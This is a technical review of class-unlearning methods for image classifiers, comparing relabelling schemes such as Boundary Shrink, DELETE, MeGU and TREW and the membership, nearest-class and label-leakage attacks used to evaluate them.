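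In the example image, the logit for automobile is 2.55 above truck, 3.81 above ship and 4.50 above cat. Truck is the closest, but the label also depends on how quickly each gap closes as the pixels change. If the step raises truck by 3 and ship by 5 relative to automobile, ship ends 1.19 above automobile and truck only 0.45 above, so the label is ship even though the network rated truck higher on the original image. Boundary Shrink can therefore use information that the output on the original image does not contain. Its labels can also be noisy, because a large step may carry the image past the nearest boundary into a class further away.

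Chen and colleagues call training on random labels the intuitive method, but reject it for two reasons. First, random labels also move the boundaries between the kept classes at random, which lowers accuracy on those classes. Their plots of a retrained model's decisions showed that it assigned most forgotten images to specific classes, usually near the edge of a class's region. The nearest wrong label is meant to reproduce this pattern. Second, random labels weaken privacy because they leave the network so uncertain about the forgotten images that those images stand out.

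Choosing the nearest label is not enough to keep an image near the edge of its new class, because cross-entropy training on "truck" keeps raising the truck probability towards 1 and so moves the image deep into the truck region. Chen and colleagues trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, ten thousand times smaller than the rate for the original network. The short run and low learning rate may have kept the images near the edge.

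In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Boundary Shrink reduced forget accuracy on test images to 5.94%, against 7.50% for random labels, and kept slightly more accuracy on the other classes. When Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10, Boundary Shrink had the higher retained accuracy on test images with ResNet-18, but random labels did better with the three other networks they tried. The argument about random boundaries is plausible, but it can't be used to reliably predict which rule will do less damage.

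The search also takes time. Chen and colleagues report that Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10, while their other method, which needs no search, was 29.7 times as fast. Computing one extra gradient per image should take about as long as one more epoch on the forget set, so the implementation may account for much of this difference.

### A more careful search for the boundary

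A single step can also fail to reach the boundary. The original network then still predicts "automobile" for x′, and the image gets its correct label back unless the developer excludes that class. Nahass and colleagues argue that one step often gets stuck because the loss is a very irregular function of the pixels. They replace it with a series of shrinking steps, in which δ is the total change to the image so far:

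δ ← δ + εₜ · sign(g + λδ + γz), with εₜ = c/t

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, z is random noise that helps the search escape dead ends, and γ sets the strength of the noise. The term λδ is meant to keep the altered image close to the original, but its printed sign is wrong, because adding a multiple of δ to an uphill step makes the change larger. When λ and γ are both zero, the update is the same as in Boundary Shrink.

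Nahass and colleagues prove that their search, with noise added, converges to a point where the gradient is small in expectation. They take this to mean that the search finds a point on the decision boundary, but a small gradient does not guarantee that. If the network gives an image a probability near 1 of showing an automobile, the loss is close to zero, and the gradient can be tiny before the search takes its first step.

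They report that their method often forgets more than Boundary Shrink when they remove between 1% and 100% of a CIFAR-10 class. In a separate test on one whole class, the extra term gave no benefit. With hard labels and no noise, setting λ to zero gave a forget accuracy of 8.9% and a retained accuracy of 84% on held-out images. Setting it to 0.1 gave 9.4% and 81%, both worse. There is little evidence that a better search for the boundary produces better labels for whole classes.

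### Boundary Expanding

Chen and colleagues' faster method, Boundary Expanding, avoids choosing among the kept classes:

1. Add one output to the classifier head, for a class that has no images. Chen and colleagues call it the shadow class.
2. Label every image in the forget set with the shadow class.
3. Fine-tune the enlarged network on these images.
4. Delete the extra output, so that the network has its original shape again.

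A shadow class avoids labelling automobiles "truck" or "cat", so the network isn't trained to put them in a class it keeps. After the shadow class is deleted, softmax divides the probability among the original classes. Suppose that after training, the network gives the example image a probability of 0.95 for the shadow class, 0.03 for truck, 0.01 for automobile, 0.006 for ship and 0.004 for cat. Deleting the shadow class changes these to 0.60 for truck, 0.20 for automobile, 0.12 for ship and 0.08 for cat, so the network no longer recognises the automobile.

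The loss does not guarantee this outcome, because it depends only on the probability of the shadow class. If the automobile and truck values were 0.03 and 0.01 instead, the loss would still be 0.05, but deleting the extra output would raise automobile to 0.60, and the network would recognise the image. Training pushes each old logit down in proportion to its probability, so automobile falls much faster than the others at first. But the push weakens as the shadow class's probability grows, even if automobile has not yet dropped below truck.

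This may be why Boundary Expanding removes less of the class than Boundary Shrink. On CIFAR-10 training images, Chen and colleagues measured a forget accuracy of 8.96% for Boundary Expanding and 5.94% for Boundary Shrink. Zhou and colleagues found a wider gap, with 11.32% for Boundary Expanding and 0.28% for Boundary Shrink.

### Soft targets

A hard label says that an automobile is a truck and bears no resemblance to a ship. The masked target keeps the original network's view of how the image compares with each kept class. For forgotten class a, it is

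tₐ = 0, and tₖ = pₖ / (1 − pₐ) for every other class

where p is the original network's output. In the example, this divides 0.07, 0.01 and 0.02 by 0.10. Zhou and colleagues' method, DELETE, uses the target as follows:

1. Make a copy of the trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Run a batch of forget-set images through the copy, replace the logit of the forgotten class with −∞, and apply softmax. The result is the target t.
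3. Run the same images through the network that is to forget, which gives the output p.
4. Take a training step that reduces the divergence KL(t ‖ p), then move to the next batch.

Replacing the forgotten class's logit with −∞ gives that class zero probability, because exp(−∞) is zero, and removes its term from the softmax denominator. The other classes' probabilities keep their proportions and sum to one. Dividing those probabilities by 1 − pₐ would give the same target, but using −∞ avoids dividing by a number close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the forgotten class. The copy stays frozen, so each image keeps the same target throughout fine-tuning.

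At the first step, the kept classes are already in the right proportions to each other, so the gradient comes only from the forgetting term. Automobile falls as fast as under a hard label, and the three kept classes rise in proportion to their existing probabilities. The gradient reaches zero when the output matches the target.

Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *RKLU*, start from the same output but divide the forgotten class's probability equally:

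tₐ = 0, and tₖ = pₖ + pₐ / (K − 1) for every other class

With four classes, each kept class gains 0.90/3 = 0.30. Truck is still first, followed by ship and cat. Kumar and colleagues stress that their target preserves this order, but it does not preserve the proportions. Truck was seven times as probable as cat in the original network's output, and is only 1.2 times as probable in the new target. The higher the original probability of the forgotten class, the closer the target is to the uniform one that random labels give on average.

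Flattening the masked target until it was nearly uniform did great damage in Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, yet Kumar and colleagues report good results. Their experiments on whole image classes used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Spread evenly over the other 199 classes, an automobile probability of 0.90 adds only 0.0045 to each, so a truck probability of 0.07 becomes 0.0745 and remains far higher than the rest. If the network were 99.9% certain, however, each class would gain 0.005 and a truck probability of 0.0007 would hardly stand out, so having many classes helps only when the network gives the wrong ones appreciable probability.

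In these tests, equal sharing removed the class completely from all three networks. With ResNet-18, it kept 66.47% accuracy, compared with 57.21% for Boundary Shrink. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the two methods were nearly identical, at 84.07% and 84.06%. These figures appear to come from held-out images. Kumar and colleagues did not compare their method with random labels or the masked target, so their results do not show whether equal sharing is better than keeping the proportions. They also removed a topic from two text classifiers trained on newsgroup posts. Forget accuracy fell to zero in both, which suggests that the approach is not specific to images.

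Soft targets can also fail badly. In one CIFAR-10 test, Nahass and colleagues trained on the network's raw output scores for the forget set instead of hard labels, taking the scores from each image's altered version at the boundary. Forget accuracy on held-out images fell to 0.1%, but retained accuracy fell from 84% to 18%. The masked target comes from the original image and is a proper set of probabilities, which may explain why it works much better.

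*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines soft labels with gradient ascent. Ordinary label smoothing replaces the one-hot label y with (1 − α)y + α/K, which moves a little weight from the true class to all the classes. The paper's method makes α negative and raises the loss instead of lowering it. With four classes and α = −1, the label puts a weight of 1.75 on automobile and −0.25 on each other class. Raising the loss on this label pushes automobile down and the three wrong classes up. In the example, the automobile logit starts to fall at a rate of 0.85, compared with 0.10 under plain gradient ascent. The method starts fast, as relabelling does, but the loss can still rise without limit, so there is no point at which training would stop by itself.

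### When a label is too near or too far

Most of these rules favour a wrong class that resembles the right one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MeGU* that if the new class is too similar, the images to be forgotten stay where they were among the network's features and the network does not really forget them. If it is too different, the network may memorise the new labels or lose the structure of its features.

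A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the feature extractor produces just two numbers, one for wheels and metal and one for a low body. The classifier head has weights (2, 1) for automobile, (2, −1) for truck and (−2, 0) for cat. When the network is almost certain of "automobile", training on label r moves the image's feature vector in the direction of r's weights minus automobile's weights:

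- For "truck", the direction is (0, −2). The wheel feature does not change, and the automobiles move together a short way towards the trucks.
- For "cat", the direction is (−4, −1). Most of the change weakens the wheel feature.

Relabeling automobiles as "truck" can bring forget accuracy to zero while the automobiles still form a tight group inside the truck region, so a small adjustment to the head could separate them again. Relabeling them as "cat" changes the features much more. However, it can also weaken the network's response to trucks, even though no truck has a new label, because the network uses the same wheel feature to recognize both vehicles.

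As a compromise, Wang and colleagues choose a class at a middle distance. They estimate distances with a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. For ten training images of each class, they ask the model, true or false, whether the image shows each class in turn. Each question follows two solved examples. They use the probability of the answer "true" as a similarity score. This takes 1,000 questions for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for CIFAR-100, but the developer can ask them once and reuse the answers for every later request.

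The method then turns these scores into labels:

1. Average the scores over the ten images of each class l and rescale them to sum to one. The result tₗ is a list of how strongly images of class l resemble every class, including their own.
2. Put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix T.
3. Take the classifier's output p(x) for a forget-set image, and set the probability of the forgotten class to zero.
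4. Multiply the matrix by this output, which gives each class j the score Rⱼ = Σₗ Tⱼₗ pₗ(x), summed over the kept classes l.
5. Rank the classes by score and take the one in position ⌊Kτ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.3.

With ten classes, this picks the third-ranked class. The following invented similarities show the calculation for the example image, whose output supplies the weights in the column headings:

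| Candidate label | Truck images (0.07) | Cat images (0.01) | Ship images (0.02) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0233 |
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.0447 |
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.0110 |
| Ship | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.0210 |

With four classes, ⌊4 × 0.3⌋ is 1, so the replacement label is the one in first position, truck. The third position, which the method would use with ten classes, is ship.

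Automobile, the class to be forgotten, ranks second. Step 3 removes the classifier's direct contribution to that class's score, but similarity to trucks can still raise the score, and neither the formula nor the pseudocode excludes the class from the ranking. A developer who follows them literally could relabel some automobiles as automobiles.

Setting the automobile probability to zero also removes the automobile column of the matrix, which holds all of the language model's output about automobile images. The label then depends only on the model's output about trucks, cats and ships. If the classifier's second choice is truck, the ranking mostly reflects what trucks look like.

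Wang and colleagues combine the two sources because each has a weakness. The classifier tends to be overconfident and to favour very few wrong classes, so its output alone could give most of the forget set the same label. The matrix alone would give every automobile the same label, even though automobiles look different from one another. They report that the combined rule spread the labels for the bird class of CIFAR-10 fairly evenly over the other classes.

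The parameter τ sets the rank as a share of the number of classes, so a value of 0.3 selects a different rank depending on the data set. On CIFAR-100, it selects the 30th most similar class. If the class being removed is rocket, that class may have little in common with it, so it is doubtful that the rule still provides the related labels that Wang and colleagues describe.

They tested different values of τ on CIFAR-100, with three runs each. They cut the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 so that forgetting would be incomplete and differences would show. Labels that were too similar held back forgetting. Accuracy on the retained classes showed hardly any clear pattern because it was already close to its ceiling. These results support the warning about similar labels, at least for short training at a low learning rate, but leave the warning about distant labels largely untested.

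### MeGU's ablation

MeGU also changes the images. For each replacement label, Wang and colleagues compute a noise pattern that the original network classifies as that class, and another that it classifies as something other than the forgotten class. They add a mix of the two, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, to the forget-set images. The first pattern should preserve features that the old and new classes share, and the second should disrupt features that belong only to the forgotten class. The network trains on these altered images and 10,000 randomly chosen retained images.

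Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time to separate the effects of the labels and the noise. They tested two CIFAR-100 classes, rocket and mushroom, with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the forget accuracy, apparently measured on test images. The last column comes from the paper's main comparison and shows a method the paper calls "Amnesiac".

| Network and class | Random labels with noise (%) | Guided labels without noise (%) | Guided labels with noise (%) | "Amnesiac" (%) |
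|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rocket | 56.51 | 3.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, mushroom | 57.12 | 4.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ViT, rocket | 56.51 | 3.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ViT, mushroom | 72.66 | 10.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that the guided labels caused the drop in recognised rockets from 56.51% to zero. The paper cites Graves and colleagues for "Amnesiac" and does not describe the procedure, but it is probably ordinary relabelling with random labels, since subtracting stored updates is so poorly suited to removing a whole class. If so, random labels without noise removed the class completely in all four cases, while guided labels without noise left between 3% and 10%.

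The random labels may have failed because of the noise. Each image carries a pattern that the original network already classifies as the new label. A rocket randomly labeled "lamp", for example, also carries lamp-like noise, so the network can produce the label from the noise alone. Training may then do little to change how the network classifies clean pictures of rockets, which are what the test uses. A guided label has at least some connection to the picture itself.

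The table gives the same result for random labels on the rocket class, 56.51%, for both ResNet-18 and the vision transformer. An exact match to two decimal places is unlikely because the two networks have very different designs and start from different accuracies, 82.81% and 93.14%. One of the values may be a copying error, but the table doesn't show which.

A fair test of the labels would compare guided labels with random ones, both without noise, using the same retained images, learning rate and number of epochs. The ablation has no run with random labels and no noise, and the "Amnesiac" column is only a partial substitute because its training settings may differ.

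## When all forgotten images are sent to one wrong class

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the test images with that combination. If the forgotten class is automobile in CIFAR-10, forget accuracy depends only on the cell that counts automobile images classified as automobiles, and successful forgetting brings that count to zero. The other nine cells in the row show how the model classified the rest of the 1,000 automobile test images. These images may be spread over all nine kept classes or concentrated in one.

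### How one receiving class ends up with everything

The simplest cause is that the developer chose one wrong label for the whole class, such as "cat" for every automobile. This rule works as well on new automobiles as on the training images.

Choosing labels from the network's own ranking can have the same effect unintentionally. The rule picks a label for each image separately, but if the network ranks truck second for 4,900 of the 5,000 automobiles, the outcome is almost the same as labeling them all "truck". Wang and colleagues did not rely on the classifier alone in MeGU because of this risk. They attribute the problem to the classifier's overconfidence and warn that fine-tuning on so few different labels may teach the network only "a simple output bias".

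Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing all the logits by the same number makes a network less confident but leaves truck in second place. The result depends on whether different automobiles have different runners-up. A well-trained network tends to give images of one class very similar feature vectors, so the head ranks the other classes in much the same order for all of them. This would explain both the high confidence and the shared runner-up.

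Wang and colleagues' evidence is a chart showing that MeGU spread its labels for CIFAR-10's bird images fairly evenly across classes. The chart covers only these labels, assigned before any fine-tuning, so it does not show how uneven the classifier's labels would have been or how the network classified birds afterwards. Wang and colleagues also assume that an even spread is desirable, which the behaviour of retrained models gives reason to doubt.

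### The harm that retained accuracy misses

Suppose that before forgetting, a classifier labels 1,000 test images "truck". Of these, 950 are trucks and 50 are images of other kept classes. The precision of the label, which is the share of "truck" predictions that are correct, is 95%. Then the developer removes the automobile class, and all 1,000 automobile test images arrive in the truck column:

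| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks labelled "truck" | 950 | 950 |
| Other kept images labelled "truck" | 50 | 50 |
| Automobiles labelled "truck" | 0 | 1,000 |
| Precision of "truck" | 95% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy on truck images | 95% | 95% |

More than half of the images that the network now labels "truck" show something else. Retained accuracy does not reflect this, because it counts only images of the kept classes, which the network still classifies as before. Forget accuracy is zero, which is the ideal score.

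The damage depends on how many automobiles the classifier is given in use. With 100 automobiles instead of 1,000, precision would fall only to 86%. If the developer removed the class because automobiles no longer appear in the input, precision would hardly fall at all. In face recognition, the person who asked for erasure may well walk past the camera again. A system fine-tuned to label all of that person's photographs as one colleague would then give both people the colleague's name every time.

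The number of wrong predictions is the same whether the automobiles all go to one class or are spread across several. Suppose each of the nine kept classes starts with 950 correct and 50 false predictions. If each class receives a ninth of the automobiles, precision drops to 85.5% for every label. If truck receives them all, its precision drops to 47.5% and the other eight stay at 95%, for an average of 89.7%. Sending them all to truck therefore gives slightly better average precision but is much worse for anyone who relies on the label "truck".

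### Retrained models have a favourite class too

Retraining from scratch can produce nearly the same table, since the retrained model also labels most automobiles as trucks. If it labeled 900 of the 1,000 automobiles in the example as trucks, the precision of "truck" would be 50%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also left out each of the other CIFAR-10 classes in turn, and each retrained model assigned images of the missing class mainly to a few similar classes.

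Plots of the network's features show the same thing. Automobiles and trucks form separate clusters in the original model but merge in the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, beavers merge with shrews. This makes sense because the retrained model was never trained to tell the merged classes apart. For example, it learnt to classify objects with wheels and metal as trucks, and its training data contained no counterexamples.

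Some classes have no single obvious neighbour. When the same researchers used their own unlearning method to remove the willow tree class from a CIFAR-100 model, the model classified 25% of the willow images as palm tree, 17% as forest and 14% as oak tree. In Chen and colleagues' plots of a retrained CIFAR-10 model, the forgotten images also lie around several clusters.

So a lopsided row is a fault only if it differs from the row of the retrained model. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares a and b:

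TV(a, b) = ½ Σₖ |aₖ − bₖ|

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The following invented shares use the four-class example:

| Model | Truck | Cat | Ship | Distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Every automobile to truck | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Every automobile to cat | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

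Sending all forgotten images to one class gives both the best and the worst match to retraining, depending on the class. Labeling them all "truck" comes closer to retraining than a perfectly balanced spread across classes does, while labeling them all "cat" gives a result almost as far from retraining as possible.

If users keep submitting automobiles, a developer who wants to match the retrained model must accept that "truck" becomes an unreliable label. A classifier with a "none of these" output would avoid this problem. Boundary Expanding has such an output, the shadow class, until its last step deletes it. Keeping the shadow class would protect the precision of "truck", but the model would then behave differently from one retrained on the nine kept classes.

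### The nearest-class attack

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this behaviour into a test. They imagine an attacker who receives a model and the name of a class, and has to decide whether the model ever trained on that class. The model is either a retrained one or one that went through unlearning. For automobiles, the attack works like this:

1. Train several models from scratch without automobiles. The main experiments use three.
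2. Take one of these models and one kept class, for example truck. Train a small yes-or-no classifier that uses only the truck logit to separate truck test images from test images of the other kept classes.
3. Apply this classifier to the automobile test images, and record the share that it accepts as trucks.
4. Repeat for every kept class and average over the retrained models. The class with the highest share is the nearest class.
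5. Run steps 2 and 3 on the suspect model for the nearest class only, and compare its share with that of the retrained models.

The target is the retrained models' share, so a higher score is better only until it reaches that share. The table shows four results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The first column is the test just described. In the second column, the attacker had no access to the training data and trained a single comparison model on separate images. The third column is the average from removing each of the ten classes in turn.

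The last column shows results for a different attack, U-LiRA. The attacker applies the same unlearning procedure to some other models, retrains others without the class, and learns to tell the two groups apart by their predictions on the forget set. The ideal here is 50%, the same as guessing.

| Model | Nearest class, automobile (%) | Same, without training data (%) | Nearest class, all ten classes (%) | U-LiRA (%) |
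|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.10 | 83.1 | 95.27 | – |
| Fine-tuning on retain data | 76.65 | 66.8 | 84.78 | 72.57 |
| Random labels | 35.18 | 26.1 | 49.21 | 96.79 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 21.53 | 11.6 | 25.73 | 81.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.14 | 12.8 | 28.15 | 84.47 |

Both relabelling methods score far from the retrained model. Random labels should do badly on this test, since on average they teach the network to treat truck like any other wrong class. Boundary Unlearning's low score is more surprising, because Boundary Shrink, one of its two versions, is designed to find the nearest class.

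The test's use of logits may explain this. Suppose that real trucks have a truck logit of about 10, images of other kept classes have about 0, and the yes-or-no classifier uses a threshold of 5. An automobile with a truck logit of 3 and lower logits for every other class counts as a truck in the confusion matrix, but the test rejects it. Boundary Shrink aims to leave forgotten images near the edge of their new class, where this is likely to happen, and Boundary Expanding never raises the truck logit. A low score therefore shows that the unlearned model gives automobiles lower truck logits than a retrained one does, but it doesn't prove that the unlearned model assigns them to another class.

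Which relabelling method looks better also depends on the test. Random labelling comes closer to retraining in all three nearest-class columns, but under U-LiRA an attacker detects it almost every time and is less successful against Boundary Unlearning. We can conclude that neither method imitates retraining well, but not that one is better than the other.

SalUn, which trains on random labels but updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set, passes the usual tests but fails the nearest-class test. Averaged over the ten classes, its forget accuracy was zero, its retained accuracy was 92.11% (apparently on test images), and its ordinary membership inference score was 96.33, against 100 for retraining. Its nearest-class score was 9.62, the lowest in the comparison.

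### Aiming for the right amount of concentration

If retrained models favour similar classes, a soft target can be made to favour them as well. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues start from the masked target, which keeps the original network's proportions among the kept classes, and tilt it towards the classes that most resemble the forgotten one:

qₖ = tₖ exp(β sₖ) / Σⱼ tⱼ exp(β sⱼ)

Here t is the masked target, sₖ is the similarity between class k and the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. The forgotten class keeps a probability of zero. The similarities come from comparing the classes' weight vectors in the classifier head, so they are the same for every automobile image. Among all targets with the same average similarity to the forgotten class, this formula gives the one closest to the original network's output in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

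For the automobile image from the earlier examples, the masked target is 0.70 for truck, 0.10 for cat and 0.20 for ship. With invented similarities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 and β = 10, the tilted target is 0.83 for truck, 0.03 for cat and 0.14 for ship.

The method, now named TREW, fine-tunes on these targets and on the retain set with its true labels. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), calls the method TRW and the nearest-class attack MIA-NN. The newest version of the paper calls the attack CMIA.

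Varying β shows how much the tilt matters when the forgotten class is automobile:

| Target | Nearest-class score (%) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked target (β = 0) | 47.2 | 94.35 |
| β = 5 | 76.1 | 94.37 |
| β = 10 | 82.1 | 94.28 |
| β = 15 | 87.8 | 93.78 |
| β = 20 | 98.6 | 77.67 |
| Retrained model | 90.1 | 94.58 |

The masked target does not concentrate automobiles enough in one wrong class. The original network learnt to tell automobiles from trucks, and its output still reflects that distinction after the automobile probability is removed. A moderate tilt closes most of the gap with almost no loss in retained accuracy. The paper describes the score of 98.6 as even greater robustness, but by the paper's own standard that score is too high and a worse match than 87.8.

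Tailoring the similarities to each image worked worse than using one set per class, scoring 65.6 against 82.1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute this to the fact that retrained models move the whole forgotten class towards a few neighbouring classes, with little variation from image to image. If so, MeGU's attempts to give each image its own label and keep the labels balanced make the model less like a retrained one.

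TREW is not undetectable. U-LiRA still told it from retraining 71.12% of the time, hardly less often than plain fine-tuning on the retain set.

### The Streisand effect

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to remove a photograph of her house from a public collection, and the lawsuit made the picture famous. Golatkar and colleagues use the term "Streisand effect" for cases where a model's odd outputs after unlearning draw attention to what was removed.

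A model's outputs on the forgotten images can look suspicious in at least two ways. They may be too even, as with random labels, or the model may confidently assign every image to a class it does not resemble, as when all automobiles are relabeled "cat". The label "truck" would be much less suspicious, because a model that had never trained on automobiles would probably classify them as trucks too.

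Chen and colleagues looked for the first kind in the entropy of the outputs:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log 9, or 2.20, when nine classes share it equally. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model had low entropy on all its training images, including those to be forgotten. Retraining clearly raised the entropy on the forgotten class. Random labels raised it well above the retrained model's level, while both versions of Boundary Unlearning stayed closer to that level.

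Chen and colleagues say that with random labels, the outputs are excessively uncertain and the model predicts all the forgotten images as one specific class. Both can be true, although they sound contradictory. If an output gives truck 0.12 and each of the other eight kept classes 0.11, its entropy is almost exactly the maximum, but the prediction is still "truck". When outputs are this even, a tiny bias toward one class can make it the prediction for every image. That bias might come from the random draw of labels, since 5,000 labels drawn from nine classes give each class about 556, give or take 20 or so, and some classes get slightly more than others.

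Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are within a single image's output, so it cannot show that all the forgotten images are assigned to one class. Only the forgotten class's row of the confusion matrix can show that, and Chen and colleagues do not report it for random labels. Their claim about a single class is therefore possible but unsupported.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with a membership inference attack. Its success rate against random labels was relatively low on CIFAR-10 but high on photographs of ten celebrities' faces, even though the network recognised only 4.29% of the forgotten training images of faces. The same was true of gradient ascent. Chen and colleagues suggest that basic facial patterns are harder to erase. On both data sets, the attack's success rates against the two versions of Boundary Unlearning were close to its rate against the retrained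 model, and Boundary Shrink came closer.

The very low attack success rates that Chen and colleagues warn about do not protect the forgotten images, because an attacker can reverse the rule. If the attack consistently classifies these images as new because their outputs are abnormally uncertain, a second attacker who looks for abnormal uncertainty will find them.

### Finding out which class is missing

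The nearest-class attacker starts by suspecting a particular class. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who have only the unlearned model and want to know which class it forgot. If each class is a person, the answer reveals who asked for deletion.

An attacker with images of every class can submit them and see which class the model always misclassifies. Zheng and colleagues therefore concentrate on attackers with fewer resources. In one approach, the attacker copies the model's feature extractor, trains new classifier heads on small sets of images, and compares their weights with those of the unlearned model's head. Heads trained on a kept class tend to resemble the unlearned model's head more than heads trained on the forgotten class do.

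The other approach needs no existing images, because the attacker builds one for each class from random noise by model inversion, as Graves and colleagues did. The results look like noise to a person, but the model has very high confidence in those built for kept classes and much lower confidence in the one built for the forgotten class. An attacker with the weights can build the images by following the gradient. One who sees only the output probabilities can use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best images so far.

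The table gives the success rates after one class is removed, averaged over CIFAR-10 and three simpler ten-class data sets of digits and clothing. Each range covers the different rules for deciding which class looks forgotten.

| Attack | Random labels (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | 88.31–92.50 | 90.25–93.75 |
| Noise images, with the weights | 100 | 99.75–100 |
| Noise images, output probabilities only | 73.75–77.37 | 71.42–78.50 |

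These percentages are less impressive than they look because the 50% guessing rate that Zheng and colleagues compare them with is too low. They define success as the share of classes that the attacker correctly marks as forgotten or kept. When a model has forgotten one class out of ten, an attacker who always answers "nothing is missing" scores 90%, and one who names a class at random scores 82% on average. The attack that uses only output probabilities does worse than both of these strategies, and the attack that compares weights roughly matches the 90% score. Only the attack that follows the gradient clearly works. Its score of 100% means that it found the missing class and marked no other class as forgotten.

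On MNIST, the retrained models still classified 28.30% of the forgotten class correctly, whereas those retrained by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues scored zero, so the retrained column may be a poor guide for that data set. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models classified 0.08% of the forgotten class correctly, as expected.

Even so, the strongest attack does about as well against retraining as against random labels, because any model that keeps an output for a class it cannot recognise is vulnerable to it. Better replacement labels can make an unlearned model harder to tell from a retrained one, but they cannot hide the missing class from an attacker who has the weights.

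## Damage to the classes that were to be kept

A developer who removes the automobile class wants the network to keep recognising trucks, ships and cats. Relabelling often lowers accuracy on these classes, which is a form of over-unlearning. In published tests, the drop ranges from less than one percentage point to more than fifty.

### How one image's wrong label changes another image's scores

All classes share one network, so training on an automobile can change the prediction for a truck. The effect is easiest to calculate in the classifier head. As shown earlier, one training step on an automobile image x changes the weights of class k by −η(pₖ − yₖ) e(x). Leaving aside the constant bₖ, the logit of class k for some other image x′ therefore changes by

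Δzₖ(x′) = −η (pₖ − yₖ) · (e(x) · e(x′))

The last factor is the dot product of the two images' feature vectors, which is large when the images have similar features. Trucks and automobiles both have wheels and metal panels, so a fine-tuning step on an automobile image changes a truck image's scores a lot, and a cat image's scores less.

Suppose the dot product is 0.8 for a truck image and η is 1. The table shows how one step on the automobile image from the earlier examples changes the truck image's lead, meaning its truck logit minus its cat logit. In the first column, the network still gives the automobile image its original probabilities. In the second, the automobile probability has dropped to zero, which leaves 0.70 for truck, 0.10 for cat and 0.20 for ship.

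| Target for the automobile image | Change in lead at the first step | Change in lead once automobile is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Label "truck" | +0.75 | +0.32 |
| Masked target | +0.43 | 0 |
| Random wrong label, on average | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Label "cat" | −0.85 | −1.28 |

Random labels do almost no harm at first, because they raise the scores of all three kept classes by similar amounts. They do harm once the network has stopped predicting "automobile", because they keep pushing the truck probability from 0.70 down towards 1/3, which weakens the response of the truck weights to wheels and metal. The masked target doesn't have this effect, because the output already matches it. The label "truck" reduces the risk of damage to the truck class, but it would also pull a ship image with some of the same features towards "truck".

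Similar interference happens inside the feature extractor. Wang and colleagues describe each class as a set of feature patterns. Two classes such as dinosaur and wolf share some patterns, which they call associated features, and each class also has unique features. Ideally, forgetting dinosaurs would remove only the features unique to them. This description is a hypothesis about how networks represent classes, and there is no simple way to identify the shared and unique features in a trained network.

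*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) argues that objectives such as random labelling can produce large or misdirected gradients, which move decision boundaries beyond the intended region. The paper's method trains the network to treat forget-set images like unseen images of the same classes. This suits forgetting scattered examples, but it would not remove a whole class, because the original network also labels unseen automobiles "automobile".

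### Relabelling with the forget set alone

The risk to the kept classes is greatest when the developer has no retain data, because nothing in the training then corrects their falling scores. Zhou and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class under this condition. Fine-tuning on random labels lowered accuracy on the kept classes from 95.31% to 82.18% on test images and from 100% to 90.66% on training images.

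Other researchers found much less damage from the same method. The table compares three CIFAR-10 experiments, each of which removed one class without using retain data. The third is from *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026). The main figures show accuracy on test images from the kept classes, and the figures in brackets show the remaining accuracy on the removed class.

| Experiment | Network | Original (%) | Random labels (%) | Boundary Shrink (%) |
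|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All-CNN | 84.83 | 81.81 (7.50) | 83.13 (5.94) |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 95.31 | 82.18 (1.60) | 84.56 (4.50) |
| Ha and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 93.98 | 91.41 (0.70) | 87.23 (4.20) |

Random labels cost 3.0 points in the first experiment and 13.1 in the second. There are several possible reasons:

- The networks differ. All-CNN is a plain convolutional network, which Chen and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, while Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 150.
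- Chen and colleagues' network forgot less, and weaker forgetting usually does less damage.
- The fine-tuning was probably gentler. Chen and colleagues may have given random labels the same ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 as their own methods. Zhou and colleagues used 20 epochs and searched for the best learning rate between 0.0000001 and 0.01.

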